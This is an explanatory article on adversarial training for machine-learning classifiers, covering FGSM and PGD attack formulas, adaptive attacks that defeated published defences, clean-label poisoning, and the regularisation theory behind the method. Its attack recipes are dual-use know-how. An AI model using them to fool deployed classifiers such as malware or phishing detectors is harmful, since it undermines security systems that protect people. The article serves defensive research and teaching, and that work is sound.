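# Adversarial training with correctly labelled examples, and how well it withstands adaptive attackers

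## What is adversarial training, and what are correct labels?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer alters some training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, then trains it to give the right answer on the altered versions too. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though researchers have also tried the method on malware and intrusion detectors, game-playing agents and language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing (taking a model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification (proving properties of a network mathematically). How much protection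 adversarial training gives depends on how the developer makes the altered inputs and whether the attacker has studied the finished model.

### How an attacker fools a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a photograph, x is a long list of pixel brightness values. The label also depends on the function's parameters, written θ, and a neural network may have millions of them.

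To set the parameters, the developer needs a measure of error. This measure is the loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the model gives a high probability to the right label y and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. A model that gives the right label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

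The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the calculation, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Ordinary training repeatedly takes the gradient with respect to the parameters θ and moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead keep θ fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input x, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.

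Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an image network, and a photograph that the network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the attack, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints these confidence values. The ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The altered picture is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model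 gets it wrong. Some adversarial examples still work outside the computer. OpenAI describes one that an experimenter printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a smartphone, and the classifier still labelled a washer as a safe.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.5 and n = 1,000, it rises by 5, although each input moves by only 0.01.

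The definition limits the attacker's changes because an attacker without limits could replace the panda with a real gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. The perturbation set contains every change the attacker may make, and ε is its size. In most image research the set is an ℓ∞ ball, which means that no pixel may change by more than ε. A sensible ε depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people still read the digits easily.

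The defender assumes a perturbation set, but a real attacker can make changes outside it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without calculating gradients.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated ε. The two can differ widely. One of the MNIST networks in the 2014 work misclassified 0.94% of clean test digits, and the same kind of network misclassified 89.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, so clean accuracy was about 99% and robust accuracy about 11%. A robust accuracy figure means little without its attack and ε. Even with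 them, it is only an upper limit on accuracy against the worst inputs allowed by ε, because a better attack might find errors that the named attack missed.

### What the attacker knows, and when the attack is made

A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and so can calculate gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST's taxonomy calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without access to the parameters can build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target, and many of them work there too. Access still makes some difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes)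 kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried, and more than 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other models.

For judging adversarial training, it matters more whether someone designed the attack specifically against this defence than how much access the attacker has.

A stored attack is a collection of adversarial inputs that someone made in advance and reuses unchanged, so the inputs are not adapted to the model being tested. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used one to test network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), which sort traffic into normal and malicious. Alatawi ran eight attack algorithms against a single neural network, collected about a million altered records of malicious traffic, and used those records to test fourteen other detectors as well.

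A standard attack is a published algorithm that the tester runs on the defended model to generate new adversarial examples, without redesigning the algorithm for that defence. FGSM is one, but projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger and more common. PGD takes many small gradient steps instead of FGSM's single step, and after each one it moves the input back into the perturbation set if it has left.

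An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after the defence is fixed, knowing how it works. Defences that stop existing attacks can fail against adaptive ones. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended outcome) from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Carlini and Wagner wrote three new attack algorithms that succeeded 100% of the time. These algorithms worked just as often on undistilled networks, which showed that the defence did little and that the earlier attacks had been too weak to reveal this. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later project in which Tramèr and co-workers used adaptive attacks to get round 13 published defences.

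An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence, so white-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. For example, someone who downloads a model's parameters and runs PGD with the default settings has complete access but has not adapted the attack to the defence. NIST's taxonomy classes adaptive attacks as white-box because they assume knowledge of the defence, but "robust to white-box attacks" does not necessarily mean that anyone tried to break that defence in particular.

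### The definition and where it came from

Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial training as a method that augments the training data with adversarial examples "generated iteratively during training using their correct labels". In practice, one round of training runs like this:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Run an attack on the current version of the model to find, for each input, a perturbation within the set that raises the loss. This is the inner attack.
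3. Give each perturbed input the label that the original input had.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, with or without the clean ones.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

The word "iteratively" in the definition refers to step 5. An example that fooled the model a thousand updates ago may not fool it now, so the method generates new examples against the current model.

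Adversarial training developed over about four years. Researchers had known since 2004 that spammers could evade simple linear filters. Around 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, calculated changes to images could also fool deep neural networks, and they coined the term "adversarial example". They also tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, which regularised the network somewhat, helping it do better on inputs it had not seen. But each example required a slow optimisation, and Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, later wrote that this had made it hard to experiment much.

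FGSM removed that obstacle because it needs only one gradient calculation per input. The 2014 training objective gave equal weight to the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version, and training continually regenerated the FGSM versions. Error under FGSM on MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This large gain was against the same attack used in training, so it does not show how the network would have fared against a stronger one. On the examples it still misclassified, the network's average confidence was 81.4%.

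Mądry and colleagues then put the whole procedure into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation set, δ is a particular perturbation, and E is the average over the data. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer then chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation, which is the outer minimum. If the developer could solve both problems exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no attack inside S would work. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with PGD, restarted from many random points, and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their experiments gave good evidence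 for the conjecture but did not prove it, and the conjecture covers only perturbations inside S.

### Where the correct label comes from

In the formula, the attacker chooses δ but y stays the same, so a perturbed example keeps its original label. After the inner attack, the model classifies the panda photograph as a gibbon, but its label in the training data is still "panda". No person labels the altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to active learning, in which a model picks new inputs and asks a human to label them. In adversarial training, they wrote, "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human.

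The correct label for a perturbed example is therefore the label of the original. This assumes that no perturbation in the allowed set changes what the input really is, which is a safe assumption for an image of a panda at ε = 0.007 but less safe for larger changes or other kinds of data.

Lecture slides by Protopapas for a Harvard course reduce adversarial training to four steps: generate adversarial examples, adjust the labels, add the examples to the training set, and train a new network. The slide illustrates the labelling well by showing the word "Panda" next to the altered image. The four steps are slightly misleading, though, because a reader could think the developer makes the examples once and keeps them, which would be training on a stored attack.

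### Two things it is easily confused with

One approach gives adversarial inputs their own class. Alatawi retrained intrusion detectors with three labels, Normal, Attack and Adversarial, put every perturbed attack record in the Adversarial class, and called the procedure adversarial training. It does not meet NIST's definition, because a malicious record perturbed to evade a detector is still malicious, so its correct label is Attack. The same study treated Attack as the correct label for perturbed records when it tested the original two-label detectors.

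Training with the original label pushes the model to give the same answer whether or not the perturbation is there, while training with a separate label pushes it to notice the perturbation. Noticing perturbations can be easy when they come from a few familiar tools, as they did here. A further classifier could tell with 97% accuracy which of the eight attack algorithms had produced a given record. The average share of perturbed records that passed as normal fell to 0.25 after three-label retraining, and to 0.03 when Alatawi combined many retrained models into an ensemble. (The abstract gives the starting share as 0.41, but the body of the paper gives 0.56.) But the test records came from the same eight algorithms, run against the same network, as the training records, and Alatawi claims robustness only within that setting. The result doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker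 who knew about the third class and looked for perturbations unlike the stored ones. Detectors of adversarial inputs have done poorly against such attackers, and NIST's taxonomy mentions work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed ten of them.

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training data. In the crudest version, label flipping, the attacker adds training examples with wrong labels. Adversarial training also adds strange inputs to the training set, but the developer adds them, with correct labels.

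Correctly labelled data can still be poisoned. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels them. The resulting data can look much like adversarial training data, because both can consist of perturbed inputs with correct labels. But the developer chooses perturbations that the current model gets wrong, so that the next update will correct the error, while the poisoner chooses them for their effect on what the model learns, for instance so that the finished classifier will let through one particular file.

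## Why does training on perturbed examples regularise a model?

A regulariser is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on inputs it has not seen. The usual kind is a penalty, added to the loss, that grows with the size of the model's weights. Adversarial training does not add such a penalty explicitly, but in a linear model the worst-case perturbation produces one that can be derived exactly. For a deep network the derivation holds only approximately.

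### The penalty in a linear classifier

Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model has one weight for each input number, plus a bias b, and the two classes have the labels +1 and −1. The score is w·x + b, meaning each input times its weight, added up, plus b. The margin is y(w·x + b), the score times the label. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy then takes this form:

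L = softplus(−margin), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ)

Now let an attacker move each input by at most ε. Moving input i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker can deal with each input separately. If the label is +1, the attacker moves an input down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin. Together they take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the label is −1, the attacker reverses every move, and the damage is the same. The loss under the worst perturbation is therefore

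softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

FGSM finds exactly this perturbation, because the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a multiple of −y·w and FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the result in 2014, but their printed formula has the right sign only for the label +1. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the form that holds for both labels.

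A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias gives the input x = (0.6, −0.2, 0.4), labelled +1, a margin of 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6 and a logistic loss of 0.184. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.25 can reduce the margin by 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875. The worst-case perturbed input is (0.35, 0.05, 0.15), which has a margin of 0.725 and a loss of 0.395.

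The second weight shows where the regularisation comes from. It adds 0.2 to the clean margin but lets the attacker remove 0.25. Setting it to zero would lower the clean margin from 1.6 to 1.4 and raise the margin under attack from 0.725 to 0.775. Ordinary training on this example would increase the weight, while adversarial training would shrink it. Roughly speaking, adversarial training keeps an input's weight only if the input usually favours the right answer by more than ε.

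A classifier that relies on many weak inputs is easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

### How this differs from weight decay

The standard way to keep ‖w‖₁ small is L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Adversarial training puts ‖w‖₁ inside the softplus instead. With λ = ε = 0.25, weight decay adds 0.875 to the loss in the worked example, while the attack adds only 0.211. If the same weights gave another example a margin of 8, weight decay would still add 0.875, but the attack would add less than 0.0005, because softplus is almost flat there. The adversarial penalty therefore shrinks on examples that the model already classifies correctly by a large margin.

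The penalty fades only if the model reaches margins larger than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that when the model can't, adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and that the overestimate grows as models get bigger. With several classes, weight decay treats each output as if the attacker could perturb it separately, though usually no single perturbation lines up with every class's weights. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than that ε, and left the network stuck above 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not help it generalise.

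### Which weights training ends up with

The penalty determines the proportions between the weights, even though it fades as the model grows confident. Once every perturbed training point has a positive margin, training can lower the loss indefinitely by scaling the weights up. But doubling every weight doubles both the margin and ε‖w‖₁, so scaling doesn't shrink ε‖w‖₁ relative to the margin.

Feng and Paudice proved that when logistic regression is adversarially trained by plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, its weights turn towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin over the perturbed points. Ordinary training turns them towards the direction with the largest margin on the original points. The proof assumes that some linear classifier correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training point.

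Ordinary and adversarial training can lead to very different weights. One of the paper's small datasets has two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. Ordinary training moves the weights toward a ratio of 2 to 1. Adversarial training moves them toward a ratio of 1 to 0, which ignores the second input, because the attacker can reduce the first point's second input to zero.

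An earlier proof by Li and colleagues (2020) needed step sizes exponentially small in the number of inputs. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size, which is closer to practice, but convergence is still slow. On the two-point dataset, the distance to the final direction eventually shrinks like ln ln T / ln T after T steps, which is still about 0.19 at a million steps. Feng and Paudice also show that for any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss remains above a fixed positive level. A real run may therefore stop far from the direction the theorem predicts.

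### The same penalty in regression

In linear regression the model predicts a number, and the error is r = y − w·x. The attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction and will choose the direction away from the target. The squared loss becomes

(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)²

If the limit is instead on the perturbation's length (an ℓ₂ ball), the most damaging perturbation runs along w and moves the prediction by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that, for any convex loss and any norm limiting the perturbation, the matching "dual" norm measures the weights. The logistic loss under an ℓ₂ attack is therefore softplus(ε‖w‖₂ − margin). In the worked example ‖w‖₂ is 2.29, so the ℓ₂ attack at ε = 0.25 reduces the margin by 0.573 instead of 0.875,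 and the loss is 0.306.

Multiplying out the square in the ℓ₂ case gives

r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂²

The last term is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises the sum of squared weights. The middle term makes the penalty depend on the error. Taking the gradient with respect to w shows that the two terms together act like a ridge penalty of strength ε² + ε|r|/‖w‖₂. With ε = 0.25 and ‖w‖₂ = 2.29, the strength is 0.11 for an error of 0.4 and 0.50 for an error of 4. The weights shrink more when the fit is poor, but even a perfect fit leaves a strength of ε². Unlike in classification, the penalty therefore never fades completely in regression.

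Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracked this changing penalty throughout training for a linear model with many inputs and a stream of fresh Gaussian examples. Up to constant factors, the error evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training. The ratio of the weights' size to the typical error governs the process. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the penalty at its limiting value.

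The ℓ∞ version behaves like Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty that sets many weights exactly to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues traced how each weight changed with the strength of the penalty, using records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. The curves for Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost identical.

They also found that when a linear model has more parameters than training points, adversarial training with any ε below a threshold picks the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm. Such a model can usually fit the training data perfectly in many ways. A single training point with an input of length 1 and a target of 1 shows why ε has a threshold. The best weights are some multiple a of the input, and the loss under an ℓ₂ attack is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². For any ε below 1 the minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, and for any ε above 1 it is at a = 0.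 Ridge regression with penalty λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ. A small ε therefore affects which perfect fit an over-large linear model ends up with, but does not stop it from fitting the noise in its data.

The dependence on the error makes ε easier to choose than the Lasso penalty. The right Lasso penalty depends on how noisy the data are, which the developer usually doesn't know. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for ℓ∞ adversarial training in which the required ε does not change when the noise is rescaled. In a test on predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes, adversarial training with an ε based on this bound did about as well as Lasso with a penalty chosen by full cross-validation (trying many values on held-out data).

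Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended the formula to kernel methods, which fit curves by running a linear model on a transformed version of the input. They perturbed the transformed input, which keeps the inner maximum exactly solvable. With their default ε, the method often matched cross-validated kernel ridge regression on clean data. In both studies, adversarial training did about as well as a well-tuned standard regulariser, without the tuning.

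### Deep networks: a penalty on the input gradient

A deep network has no single weight vector, so there is no exact formula for the worst perturbation. Over a short enough distance, though, the loss is close to a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

This is the linear problem again, with the input gradient in place of the weights. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest value of the right-hand side is

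L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

and FGSM reaches it. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for a whole family of norms. An ℓ₂ limit gives ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. To a first approximation, then, training on FGSM examples is ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss rises when the pixels change. The fading carries over as well. The input gradient contains a factor equal to the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right.

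There is fairly good evidence that real networks behave this way. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that networks trained with an explicit gradient penalty and networks trained adversarially gave closely matching curves, even when the training attack took many steps. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured ‖∇ₓL‖₁ on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. For one vision transformer (Swin-B), the average was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training.

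They then tested the penalty on its own by training a Swin-B network on clean images only, with ‖∇ₓL‖₁ added to the loss. They compared it with a network that had three-step PGD training at ε = 4/255. They tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks that is fixed rather than adaptive.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
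| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty, clean images only | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the gradient penalty alone gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at ε = 4/255, although the network never saw a perturbed image, and each batch took about 63% as long. This is the strongest evidence that the penalty accounts for most of what adversarial training does at small ε. The shortfall grows from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 points at 4/255, as expected from a linear approximation. The adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255, though, and might have done better at the smaller values if trained for them.

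The approximation breaks down for two main reasons. First, it becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. In the worked logistic example, it predicts that the attack at ε = 0.25 will add 0.147 to the loss, but the attack adds 0.211, so the prediction is 30% too low. At ε = 0.01, it is only about 1.5% too low. That model is linear up to the final softplus, and a deep network has many more nonlinearities.

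The second reason is that the loss can have sharp corners. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The slope of the loss jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and the gradient at x gives no information about the slope beyond the jump. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, an older image network, with ReLU and with smooth replacements. Under the gradient penalty, the ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained hardly any robustness. The version with the smooth GeLU unit had almost the same clean and robust accuracy as the same network trained adversarially. The researchers attributed the poor results of earlier gradient penalties on ImageNet largely to ReLU.

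The loss can have a small gradient at x and still rise steeply nearby, so a small gradient penalty does not prove that the network is robust. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) accounts for this by bounding the distance to the nearest adversarial example using both the gradient and a measure of how far the loss can depart from its linear approximation.

### Why random noise does little

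A developer could add random noise of the same size instead of running an attack, but in the worked example this raises the loss much less. Shifting each of the three inputs up or down by 0.25 at random gives eight possible results. Their average loss is 0.207, compared with 0.184 for the clean input and 0.395 for the worst case. Half of the eight results raise the margin, which makes the example easier.

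The difference grows with the number of inputs. With n weights of similar size, the worst perturbation moves the score in proportion to n, while random noise typically moves it in proportion to √n. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the worst perturbation moved the total by 5, and noise would typically move it by about 0.16. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the worst perturbation moves the score about 28 times as far as noise typically does.

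Noise also produces a different penalty from adversarial training. It raises the loss as often as it lowers it, so the gradient term averages to zero and only the curvature of the loss remains. Lyu and colleagues note that researchers had long known that adding Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the sum of the second derivatives. The noise penalty grows with ε² and the adversarial penalty with ε, so the noise penalty is much weaker for small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search among all the noisy versions of an input for those that are hard for the model.

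### The 2014 MNIST experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues tested these ideas on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The network already used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. They trained it on their equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, with ε = 0.25.

Clean test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so this is a difference of ten digits, too few to prove much alone. They then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600. They also used the error on adversarial validation examples to decide when to stop training, because the clean validation error had gone almost flat. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had 1.14% test error. With it, four of five runs had 0.77% error and the fifth had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

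The larger network gives the better evidence of regularisation, because adversarial training removed about a third of its errors, though the new stopping rule may account for some of that improvement. The network's average error was the best published result for networks given no information about which pixels are neighbours, but it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier method's 0.79%.

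Adversarial training cut FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%. As controls, two further networks were trained on noisy digits, one with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and the other with a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 added to every pixel. Their errors under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence, and their average confidence on these examples was above 97%. Adversarial examples made on the original network gave the adversarially trained network 19.6% error, and those made on the adversarially trained network gave the original 40.9%.

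Two side experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues show what the effect depends on. In the first, they perturbed the hidden layers instead of the input. An earlier group had found that this regularised best in a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have a fixed range. In networks whose units could grow without limit, training made the activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size mattered little. Input pixels have a fixed scale, so training can't weaken an input perturbation by enlarging them. In the second, they trained a network to give no confident answer on images of random noise. It learned this perfectly, but its test error did not improve significantly, so training on strange inputs is not enough to regularise a model.

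### Does it raise accuracy on clean data?

Later researchers have used adversarial training mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, with modest gains. Lyu and colleagues trained maxout networks with the ℓ₂ version and reported the best accuracy on MNIST without data augmentation and competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a test with scarce training data. The researchers cut down the training set, trained a network on it, and attacked that network. They shuffled the successful adversarial inputs into the training data, which at most doubled its size. Accuracy on clean test data rose in every run, by about one percentage point on average. The adversarial inputs were stored rather than regenerated during training, so the result gives no reason to expect robustness.

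*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) covers two networks that identify birds from recordings. After ordinary training, they scored 0.47 and 0.49 on clean validation data, on a precision measure averaged over classes. Adversarial training raised both scores substantially, most consistently at ε = 0.1. The researchers chose that ε on the same validation data, so the gain there is probably somewhat overstated.

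These gains fit the penalty view, because a regulariser should help most when a model has too little data or too many parameters, as in the reduced training set and the 1,600-unit MNIST network. But on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered Swin-B's clean accuracy by seven points. In the worked example, dropping the second weight discards evidence that does point to the right answer. Whether this raises or lowers accuracy on new clean data depends on how much of that kind of evidence in the training set is noise.

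## How are the training examples made, and do they keep their correct label?

Mądry and colleagues introduced the standard form of adversarial training in 2017. It relies on a theorem about the weight update that holds only approximately for neural networks. It also assumes that a perturbed image keeps its original label, which is false when ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation, is too large.

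### The objective and its two parts

The min-max formula minimises the robust loss, ρ(θ), which is the average loss when an attacker has changed every input in the most damaging way the perturbation set S allows. Mądry and colleagues took this kind of formula from robust optimisation, a field they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

Adversarial training has two parts, an inner attack that changes the images while the weights θ stay fixed, and an outer update that changes θ while the perturbed images stay fixed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the inner problem is separable because each image has its own perturbation δ, so a computer can attack a whole batch in parallel. The loss has many local maxima as the image changes and many local minima as θ changes, so training only approximates both parts, by alternating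 between a short attack and a single weight update.

### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven attack steps of size 2. With these settings, the training round becomes:

1. Take a batch of images x with their labels y.
2. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed images, using the labels y. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
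4. If a value is now more than 8 away from its original, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the final perturbed images, again using y, and update θ.
7. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

Steps 3 and 4 are PGD, which in symbols is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

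where α is the step size and Π is the projection in step 4. The label y appears in both the attack and the weight update. The attack uses it to move away from the right answer, and the update uses it to restore the right answer.

The network trains only on the perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight. The attack gets one new random start each time an image comes up in training, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting it several times on the same batch. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

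Suppose a pixel value is 100, so the attack may move it anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the loss rises with brightness at each of the first three steps, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection moves back to 108. It stays there for the other four steps if the slope stays positive, but drops to 106 if the slope turns negative. The slope can change sign because it depends on all the other values in the image, which have also moved. FGSM calculates the slope once, at the clean image, and moves the value straight to 108 or 92.

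Seven steps of size 2 can move a value by up to 14, which is more than ε but less than the full width of the range. A value that starts at 92 can therefore reach 106 but not 108. The random start matters less as the number of steps grows.

### How close does the attack come to the worst case?

PGD stops at a local peak of the loss, and the perturbation set may contain a higher one. Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture about PGD on restarts from many random points. In the largest test, they ran PGD from 10⁵ random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images until the loss stopped rising, for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

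For each image and network, the PGD runs ended at losses in a narrow range, with no outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The runs did not all reach the same peak. The peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the set would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An image therefore has many different perturbations with about equally high loss, and one run of PGD usually finds one of them.

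This is good evidence that a single start is enough, but it comes from only ten images, and every run followed the gradient. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could exist where gradient methods rarely reach it. The training attack also takes fewer steps than the runs in this experiment. Their CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate against seven steps of PGD but 45.8% accurate against twenty, so seven steps do not always reach the plateau.

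### Why the weight update is a valid training step

The weight update treats the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training image. But when θ changes, the worst perturbation may change too, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the robust loss. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967. In its simplest form, it covers a maximum of L over a closed and bounded set S, where L has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously and there is only one worst perturbation δ*. The gradient of the maximum is then the ordinary gradient of L at δ*:

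∇ρ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

This is because, after a very small change in θ, the loss at the old worst perturbation is still almost exactly the maximum, so the developer can ignore the change in δ*.

The linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), satisfies these conditions. Its worst-case input was (0.35, 0.05, 0.15), with a loss of 0.395. An ordinary gradient step on that input with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (2.114, −0.984, 0.549). Attacking the new weights from scratch gives a worst-case loss of 0.380, so the update lowered the robust loss.

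Neural networks break the theorem's conditions in three ways. First, the loss is not smooth in θ, because ReLU units and max-pooling units (which pass on the largest of several inputs) give it corners. Mądry and colleagues argue that these corners take up so little of the parameter space that training will practically never land exactly on one.

Another problem is that PGD finds a local peak, which may not be the maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that one can restrict S to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The theorem then applies to the smaller region, and the update makes progress against an attacker confined to it. This is weaker than the objective requires, since a worse perturbation may lie outside the region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that the weight update can be misleading if the inner attack falls well short of the maximum.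 According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, but the training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation it used.

The remaining problem is that several perturbations may tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that a small step against the gradient at any one of them would lower the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), with a counterexample where stepping against the gradient at a worst perturbation raises the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

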